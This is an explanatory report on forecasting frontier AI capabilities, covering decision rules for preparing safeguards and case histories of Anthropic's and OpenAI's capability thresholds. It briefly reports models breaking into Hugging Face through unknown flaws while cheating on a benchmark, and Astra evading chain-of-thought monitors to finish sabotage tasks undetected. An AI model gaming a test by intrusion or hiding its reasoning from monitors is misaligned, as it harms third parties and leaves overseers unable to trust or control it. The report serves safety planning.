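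In cybersecurity, though, the precursors have so far appeared in roughly the expected order. The AI Security Institute reports that models could barely complete beginner tasks two years before Mythos Preview. No model had completed an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them and became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack. The first expert-level success therefore gave about a year's warning of a complete simulated attack. This is a single sequence, and the institute chose the tests as models improved, but a developer would need a similar record for every danger it hopes to forecast this way.

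### Forecasting rare behaviour

A safeguards argument depends partly on how often the finished model will give harmful help across millions of requests, which a developer has to estimate from a test with perhaps a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from the smaller number of requests to the larger.

Their method gives every query an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused in testing may still have a probability of one in a million. Among more queries, the riskiest one tends to have a higher probability, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

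$$-\log Q(n) \approx \frac{K}{n^{s}},$$

where $K$ and $s$ are positive numbers fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. This has the same form as the formula that Krajewski's team used for benchmark scores, with the number of queries in place of compute.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand probability. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in queries. At that rate, two more tenfold increases bring the logarithm to about −1.8, so the developer should expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

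Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this test, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make safeguards look stronger than they are. The simulated attackers also drew every query from the same source and did not adapt, whereas a real attacker learns from each refusal and tries something else.

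The method needs the finished model to estimate each probability, so before training, a developer could at most assume that the new model will behave like its predecessor. That assumption is weakest when the developer expects a new dangerous ability, because the old model may have refused a request it could not have carried out.

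## Which safety argument should be prepared when the forecast is uncertain?

A developer should prepare the stronger argument, usually the safeguards argument, when the chance of needing it is large enough to justify the work. That chance can be well below one half. If needing safeguards and not having them would be nine times as bad as building them unnecessarily, a 10% chance is enough.

### Comparing the cost of preparing with the cost of waiting

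Let $p$ be the chance that the planned model crosses the capability threshold, and $k$ the cost of preparing the stronger argument. Let $d$ be the extra cost of needing that argument and not having it, such as months of delay. A developer that prepares early pays $k$ whatever happens. A developer that waits pays nothing if the model stays below the threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer still has to do the work and also bears the extra cost, so waiting costs $p(k+d)$ on average. Preparing is cheaper when

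$$p > \frac{k}{k+d}.$$

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, traces to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). It explains why one person acts on a small chance of a storm while another waits until the forecast is nearly certain. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) gives an equivalent test. Someone who should act on a 10% chance can act if the forecast's 90th percentile, the value the outcome has only a 10% chance of exceeding, is above the threshold.

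The model is only an illustration for an AI developer, because nobody knows $p$, $k$ or $d$ precisely and a developer can build safeguards in stages. It is still useful for finding out which uncertainties would change the decision.

### Why the spread and the bias matter

Suppose preparing costs \$10 million, being unprepared costs an extra \$90 million, and the threshold corresponds to a score of 75 on some test. The cutoff is then 10%. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the choice depends on the median and standard deviation as follows.

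| Median forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 75 | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 7% | \$6.7 million | Wait |
| 60 | 15 | 16% | \$15.9 million | Prepare |
| 65 | 10 | 16% | \$15.9 million | Prepare |
| 65 | 15 | 25% | \$25.2 million | Prepare |

All four medians are well below the threshold, so a developer that looked only at them would wait every time. Increasing the standard deviation from 10 to 15 reverses the decision. So does raising the median by 5 points, which a developer should do if its past forecasts have been 5 points too low on average.

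A developer has to estimate the standard deviation from its past forecast errors, and it has few of those. If it estimated the bias and standard deviation from five earlier forecasts, the usual small-sample correction would raise the 7% in the first row to 12%. The developer should then prepare, even though its best estimates of the median and standard deviation haven't changed.

The threshold is uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to a dangerous ability. If the threshold is 75 give or take 10, the chance of crossing it in the first row rises to 14%. A possible break in the trend has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance that a new training method raises the median to 75, the overall chance of crossing is 11%, and nearly half of that comes from the new method. Dated forecasts of the frontier have missed in both directions, so a developer that leaves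 out such a case is probably using too narrow a spread.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues recommend adjusting the cutoff when a forecast is unreliable. If events that a forecaster rated at 7% have happened 15% of the time, a user with a 10% cutoff should act on a forecast of 7%. They also note that a much more accurate forecast may be no more useful to the person using it. In the first row, halving the standard deviation to 5 would reduce the chance of crossing to about 0.1%, but the developer was going to wait anyway. The developer would learn more by checking whether its forecasts are biased.

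### Safety margins

A developer's policy may require safeguards before a model is dangerous. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, evaluations that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. The Code also gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example of what to consider when setting the margin, so a poor forecasting record would be a reason for a larger one.

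Margins also affect which argument a developer should prepare. Suppose the danger begins at 75 but the policy requires safeguards at 70, so the developer needs its safeguards argument by then. If the forecast has a median of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of needing that argument is 16%, compared with 7% if safeguards were required only at 75. However, a developer should count each uncertainty only once. If it has already widened the forecast to allow for poor elicitation, lowering the threshold for the same reason would overstate the chance.

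Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest an especially wide margin for models whose weights anyone can download, perhaps a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They also discuss comparing the upper end of a confidence interval, instead of the average, with the threshold, and collecting more data if the interval overlaps it. The choice of interval implies a judgment about how large $d$ is relative to $k$. The upper end of a 95% interval is the 97.5th percentile, so a developer that uses it will prepare even when the chance of exceeding the threshold is only 2.5%. That makes sense if $d$ is at least 39 times $k$.

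*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the margin should grow with how severe and irreversible the harm is. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than average losses would justify. For example, the Dutch nuclear regulator's limit for accidents that kill 100 people is a hundred times stricter than its limit for accidents that kill 10, although only ten times as many people die. A developer that shares this aversion to large accidents should use a lower cutoff than $k/(k+d)$.

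### Several thresholds and shared work

Policies usually set several thresholds, and the developer can apply the rule to each. Suppose a second threshold in the same risk area is 90. With a median forecast of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, the chance of reaching it is 2.3%. The developer should prepare for the threshold at 75 and wait on the one at 90, unless being unprepared for the higher one would cost at least about 43 times as much as preparing for it.

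Different risk areas often need the same protections. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, requires the same level of security against theft of model weights for its tiers on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research. The first two tiers also both include identity checks and monitoring for misuse.

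A developer could be right to build shared protections even when no single area justifies them. Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold is 7% for cyberattacks and 6% for biology, both below the developer's 10% cutoff for preparing. If the two are independent, the chance of crossing at least one is nearly 13%, so the developer should build the protections that both areas need and leave the rest for later. If the same improvement in general ability would push the model over both thresholds, the combined chance could be as low as 7%, and adding the two figures would overstate the case for preparing.

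The protections also have different deadlines. METR's example calls for strong security before the developer builds a model at the tier, but identity checks only before outsiders can use it. The framework also suggests filtering hazardous chemical and biological data out of the training set. This has to happen before pretraining, so the developer must decide whether to filter before it can test the new model.

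### Waiting for a checkpoint

Besides preparing a safety argument now or waiting for the finished model, the developer can test the model during training and decide then. The Code of Practice requires lighter evaluations at trigger points along the way, which a developer can define by time, training compute or stage of development. Each test should make the forecast less uncertain, but later tests leave less time to act on the result.

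Suppose the safety argument is due in six months and the safeguards take five months to build. A developer that waits for the finished model will be five months late if it needs them. At \$18 million a month, that is the \$90 million assumed above. A test after two months would leave it only one month late. If the chance of crossing is 16% and the test is perfectly accurate, waiting for it costs

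$$0.16 \times (\$10\text{ million} + \$18\text{ million}) \approx \$4.4\text{ million}$$

on average, less than half the cost of preparing now. A perfect test after four months would leave the developer three months late if it needed safeguards, and waiting for that would cost slightly more than \$10 million. The later test would therefore come too late to be worth waiting for, however accurate it was.

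Real checkpoint tests are not perfect. If the two-month test wrongly flags one in ten of the models that will stay below the threshold, waiting for it is still worthwhile as long as it misses fewer than about two in five of the models that will cross it. A test halfway through pretraining could well miss more than that, because it comes before the later stages of training, which seem to have produced much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

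Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry group's account of how developers test for dangerous abilities, describes the same difficulty. Some developers track perplexity and benchmark scores during training and investigate any large departure from earlier models. But benchmark scores may be a poor guide to an early-stage model that has not been fine-tuned, and it is hard to extrapolate from early snapshots to final abilities. Automated comparisons with older models take days, while closer tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the example above, the delay from a two-week test would cost another \$9 million if the developer waited for the results before doing anything else, so the developer should start on the slowest safeguards during the test.

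Some risks require a safety argument before a checkpoint is available. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires a wide release, but a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights during training. A model that acts autonomously or deceives its testers could also cause harm before release. For these risks, the developer has to rely more on the forecast it made before training.

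### Putting a price on catastrophe

One objection is that $d$ may include thousands of deaths, and nobody can say how to value those. Koessler and colleagues write that setting any risk threshold means deciding how much to value a human life or future generations, and that estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there are so few past incidents. They therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, and the cutoff here should be used the same way.

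In many cases, though, $d$ doesn't include the catastrophe. If a developer will hold back a model until it has a sound safety argument, being unprepared delays the release, and the developer can estimate the cost of that delay about as well as any other business cost. $d$ should include harm that a delay would not prevent, such as harm from someone stealing poorly protected weights. It should also include harm from the model's release if the developer might give in to commercial pressure and release it anyway. A reviewer who doubts that the developer would wait should assume a larger $d$.

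The developer doesn't need exact figures even then. Preparing is worthwhile if $d$ is more than 14 times $k$ when the chance of crossing is 7%, or more than about 5 times $k$ when it is 16%. People can therefore agree to build the safeguards even if they disagree about whether a catastrophe would cost a thousand or a million times as much.

### Always preparing for the worst

If the potential harm is large enough, a developer might skip the forecast and always prepare. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) deals with a similar choice, since a road authority could treat every road every night. The paper compares the cost of using a forecast with the costs of always acting and never acting. The forecast is useful to a given user only if using it costs less than both.

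Suppose that 20 of 100 training runs cross a threshold, and that the costs are as before. Always preparing costs \$1 billion and never preparing costs \$2 billion. Now suppose a forecast correctly predicts 18 of the 20 crossings and raises 20 false alarms. The developers pay \$380 million for 38 preparations and \$200 million for the two crossings they missed, for a total of \$580 million. This imperfect forecast saves them \$420 million compared with always preparing.

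If $d$ were \$990 million instead of \$90 million, the two missed crossings alone would cost \$2 billion, and always preparing would be cheaper. A developer could respond by preparing at smaller probabilities, but if the forecast can't reliably identify runs with less than a 1% chance of crossing, the developer should always prepare. So the objection is right about the worst dangers, and also right where preparation is cheap, as it often is for a company that only has to extend the safeguards it built for its last model.

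Even that company can't prepare for every threshold in every risk area at once, and time its staff spend on an unlikely danger delays work on a likelier one. A forecast can still help it decide what to work on first.

### Flattering forecasts

A developer that wants to save \$10 million can understate its uncertainty by reporting a standard deviation of 10 when its evidence supports 15. Koessler and colleagues raise the same worry about risk estimates, which companies can adjust to get the answer they want when the method leaves room for judgment. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give outside assessors only one part of the problem each. In a capability forecast, one assessor could predict the loss, another the benchmark score, and a third how the score relates to the danger, so that none of them could easily steer the final answer.

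The developer could also register its forecast with a reviewer before training. The record would need to include the forecast's median and spread, the test, the token budget and other elicitation details, the threshold, and the probability at which the developer will start preparing the safety argument. Once the model is finished, the reviewer can score the forecast.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe a suitable score, which penalises errors in a chosen percentile. For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the result is above the forecast and 0.1 for each point it is below. Suppose an honest developer registers a 90th percentile of 79 and a flattering one registers 73. If the model scores 60, the penalty is 1.9 for the honest forecast and 1.3 for the flattering one. If the model scores 85, the penalty is 5.4 for the honest forecast and 10.8 for the flattering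 one. Over many forecasts, a developer gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the 90th percentile it really expects. The 9-to-1 ratio of the penalties is also the ratio of $d$ to $k$ in the example.

It is difficult to get enough forecasts to score. Suppose a developer registers a 7% chance of crossing on ten separate occasions, and no model crosses. That would happen about 17% of the time even if the true chance were 16% each time, so the record is only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. The developer can learn more by scoring the predicted numbers than by counting crossings, and can add forecasts for many tests and for the larger models in its ladder. But errors on tests of the same model tend to go together, so fifty forecasts for one run provide much less evidence than fifty for separate runs.

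Registration has other drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixing a test plan in advance discourages people from changing the criteria to suit the result, but that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A reviewer could allow dated corrections and score both the original and revised forecasts. A developer that wants a good score might also test the finished model less thoroughly to make a low forecast appear correct, so someone else should run, or at least check, the final evaluation.

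The Code of Practice already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They must also explain their assumptions and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing the estimate. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that signed the code have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. A reviewer could use this to notice an unusually low forecast. Because the estimates only cover when a developer will reach a tier, judging a particular training run would also require the probabilities described above.

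### Why the finished model has to decide

A forecast can justify preparing a safety argument but not relying on it. If a developer prepares safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, it loses $k$. If it releases a model with an inability argument because the forecast gave only a 7% chance of crossing the capability threshold, it accepts a 7% chance that the argument is false. Suppose a model that had crossed the threshold and had no safeguards would have a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk would be 7 in 100,000 per year, which is 700 times the limit in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. No forecasting method described so far is accurate enough to bring the risk within that limit.

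The Code of Practice requires developers to complete a full assessment of a model before putting it on the market, whatever they predicted. Koessler and colleagues similarly treat training compute, which a developer knows in advance, as a first filter for deciding which models need scrutiny. They use measured capabilities to determine when extra safety measures are needed.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip the detailed tests for dangerous abilities on models they expect to remain well below the frontier. This is reasonable if a much stronger model has already passed those tests, because that model then provides most of the evidence. But developers can use automated benchmarks to check within days that the new model is weaker, so they have little reason to rely on the expectation alone.

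A forecast should also affect how thoroughly evaluators test a model. Suppose their tests miss one in five of the models that have crossed the threshold and never raise a false alarm. If a model tests below the threshold, the chance that it has actually crossed is about 4% if the forecast chance of crossing was 16%, but 17% if it was 50%. In the second case, the evaluators should try harder to draw out the ability before anyone makes an inability argument. By the same arithmetic, they could test less after a low forecast, but a developer shouldn't cut testing for that reason, because it made the forecast itself and benefits from a low one.

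If the evaluations remain inconclusive when the release is due, a developer that prepared both arguments can use the safeguards argument. For that argument, it only has to show that the protections would be good enough if the model were dangerous. A developer that prepared only the inability argument has to keep testing or postpone the release.

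## How have developers and regulators used capability forecasts?

Developers have mostly used forecasts as a reason to start preparing early. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned that a coming model might reach a higher level of danger, and both had matching protections in place when they first treated a model as having reached it. They based those warnings on informal extrapolation from recent tests and gave no numerical probabilities. The most serious case so far is OpenAI's model Astra, in August 2026. OpenAI's earlier warnings had named only the level below the one Astra reached, and the company paused part of its work while it strengthened its protections.

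### Testing at intervals of compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, dealt with uncertainty about the next model mainly through frequent testing. In the first version, Anthropic committed to new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation, so a training method that needs half the computation for the same result doubles effective compute.

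By October 2024 Anthropic had replaced the three-month rule with one based on six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It had also added informal forecasts, in which staff were to estimate after each round of tests how likely further training and elicitation were to raise the results before the next round. The policy prescribed no method for making these estimates.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. OpenAI also said it would forecast how risks would develop, to gain lead time for safety and security work.

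A developer that tests at intervals is forecasting that nothing dangerous will appear between one test and the next. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, described earlier, happened between two models only about twofold apart in compute, so it could have fallen entirely within one of Anthropic's intervals. Effective compute is also hard to calculate when much of a model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning, because the developer has to decide how much pretraining compute that improvement equals.

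### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic came closer to preparing a branch in 2025. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, it said that, based on its weapons tests, there was a substantial probability that its next model would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for the stronger protections described earlier. Anthropic based this forecast on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance, not on the compute or predicted loss of a planned training run.

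Anthropic had the protections ready because of the forecast, but it used test results to decide which models got them. It released two models that May. From its tests, it judged that the smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need ASL-3, and released it under the weaker standard. The tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive, so Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

Because those tests were inconclusive, nobody can properly judge the forecast's accuracy, but it was still useful. Without it, Anthropic would have had to choose in May between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with an inability argument that its tests didn't support.

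### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic had also promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic rolled back that promise in February 2026, in version 3 of the policy. In the new version, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections.

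Under the old promise, a developer caught unprepared by a missed forecast had to stop training, so most of the harm fell on the developer, as delay. If it can keep training, more of the harm may fall on other people, and the developer has weaker commercial reasons to forecast well.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies on regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and the protections around them. The policy's clearest use of a trend is its threshold for automated AI research, which is based on the rate of progress. A developer can check that threshold only by measuring past progress, so the warning may come after its models have crossed it.

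### OpenAI prepares for High

The relevant levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are High and Critical. In a June 2025 notice on biology, the company said it expected coming models to reach High. A month later it released ChatGPT agent and treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. As with Opus 4, the company started preparing because it expected the capability, and it put the protections into use out of caution about an unclear result.

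On 10 December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected the trend to continue, so it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws (zero-day exploits), or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

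The company had decided to prepare for each new model as if it would reach High, so it did not need an estimate of how likely that was and did not give one. This approach makes sense when being unprepared is far worse than preparing unnecessarily. The plan included training models to refuse clear abuse, monitoring for malicious use, hiring red teams to attack the whole system, and giving vetted defenders access to abilities that other users would not get.

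According to CISO Marketplace (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on 23 January that the company would soon reach High in cybersecurity, and in February it deployed the first model it treated as High.

The same scores would have helped little in forecasting Critical capability. On an S-curve, the rise from 27% to 76% is about 2.1 in log-odds, the scale on which the curve becomes a straight line. Another rise of that size would take the score to 96% by February 2026, leaving almost no room to distinguish a High model from a Critical one. Some of the rise may also come from specialisation, since GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specialises in coding.

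### Astra reaches Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert judgement and tests run over the previous few days. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

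OpenAI's warnings described above, which were the notices of June and December 2025 and Altman's statement in January, were all about High, not Critical. The August announcement cites recent evaluations and experts, and mentions no earlier prediction that Astra or any other model would reach Critical. OpenAI had defined Critical in advance and may have had a private forecast, but according to the public record, an early test prompted the warning.

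Outsiders had some reason to expect strong hacking ability. Before the Astra announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI argued that earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, although the details would have been hard to predict. Epoch AI made this argument after the attack, and it concerned existing models' abilities, so it wasn't a forecast that the next model would be Critical.

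OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have contained the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

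Even a perfect forecast of the ExploitBench score would not have shown whether Astra met the threshold, which is about unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Experts had to watch Astra find and exploit some of these flaws.

### What was ready

OpenAI could extend the protections against misuse it had been building since its first High model. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra let about a fifth as many through. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

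Protections inside the company were much less ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents and the largest reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. At that point, a significant number of research jobs were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more isolated computers, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

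A forecast made before training could have helped most here, because a model that can break into well-protected systems needs to be contained during training. Astra already existed when OpenAI's tests prompted concern.

The missed forecast explains only part of the delay. A developer can also forecast a model's level correctly but plan the wrong protections for it. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated only High, and the protections OpenAI had prepared for High models did not contain it. Knowing in advance that Astra would be Critical would not have corrected those protections.

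OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, a rare figure for the resources that preparation requires.

Astra's abilities also weakened one of the protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a safeguards argument depends on the monitors working, so a developer planning one would have needed to forecast Astra's control over its written reasoning as well as its hacking ability.

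| Level | Published warning | First model treated as reaching it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (weapons) | February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 1 month |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | December 2025 | A model deployed in February 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | None before the tests | Astra, August 2026 | None |

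Even the longest of these lead times would leave little time to build strong safeguards from scratch. The companies managed because they had defined the levels in 2023 and had begun some of the work before issuing the warnings.

### Safety cases before a training run

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make the safety argument earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says they should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

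*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The case covers how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it, and monitors it. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

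The three technical parts concern safeguards, but the case still depends on a prediction of the model's abilities. A model gains skills during reinforcement learning, so isolation that is strong enough at the start may be too weak by the end. The reviewers therefore need either an upper estimate of how capable the model will become or tests during the run that show in time whether to stop it.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that companies behind the frontier can adapt, with blanks for the threshold scores. A company that adopts it promises to develop scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. It also promises to give an outside auditor updated estimates every three to six months of when its models will exceed them, and to send its chief executive periodic forecasts so that the organisation can prepare.

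Once a model passes the first set of thresholds, the template requires a "pre-scaleup safety case" before the company trains its leading models further. The company has to argue, from test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour, that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. A third party has to approve the argument, and the company may scale up only as far as the argument allows. The company has to repeat full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months, whichever comes first.

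In a hypothetical case, a company's latest model scores 10% on a hacking test, and the company's threshold is 30%. If the log-odds of success rise by 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, a model will reach the threshold with about 8 times as much compute, well after the next round of tests. If they rise by 2.5, a model will reach it with only 3.5 times as much, before those tests. For its safety case, the company therefore has to rule out the faster rise, which is difficult with scores from only a few small models.

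METR's template calls for more forecasting than companies used in any of the decisions described above. But it is a draft for companies to fill in, so it doesn't show that any company has made such forecasts well. The clearest public example of a forecast used as part of a safety argument remains METR's own extrapolation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which set an upper bound on the capabilities of OpenAI's models for six months.

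### Legal duties

European regulators ask developers to predict their compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will be met, and the Commission's guidelines call for developers to estimate the compute before a large pretraining run begins. Compute is an input that the developer controls, and estimating it does not directly predict what the model will be able to do. The Code of Practice's timelines to higher risk tiers, described earlier, are closer to capability forecasts, and developers may give them as date ranges or probability distributions. But the timelines cover a company's future models in general, so they need not include a forecast for a particular run. OpenAI has written a separate framework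 for its duties under the AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. The framework's risk assessments cover models that the company has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, some that it uses only internally.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on measurements including perplexity, the quantity they forecast best (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would promise not to go past a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

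On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made limits of this kind part of a broader plan to restrict how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes the original's two principles: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

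A perplexity limit is appealing because a developer with a good scaling ladder would know before training that a planned run was going to cross it, and could prepare the required evidence or make the run smaller. A developer can't do this if checking the threshold requires testing the finished model.

It is hard to tell which capabilities a given perplexity value implies. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises the figures in Pachocki's essay, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't specify them, so a developer could not use the prediction to choose between a cyber safeguard and a biology safeguard.

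The date is uncertain too. If OpenAI's figure kept falling as fast as it has since February 2026, it would go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly three or four years.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, welcomes the data but includes an objection from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. The post adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities despite nearly three years of progress between them. It also points out that developers split text into tokens differently, which makes their figures harder to compare. A regulator could still follow one company's models over time.

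Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, while o3 scores 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

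In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of the first problem using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow their progress by only about half. Ivanov is not sure that the result would hold for them, especially if a cap left them with no other way to improve their models.

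These objections apply to using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers can measure those three only once a model exists, so the earliest warning under a rule that used all four measures would still come from the loss forecast.
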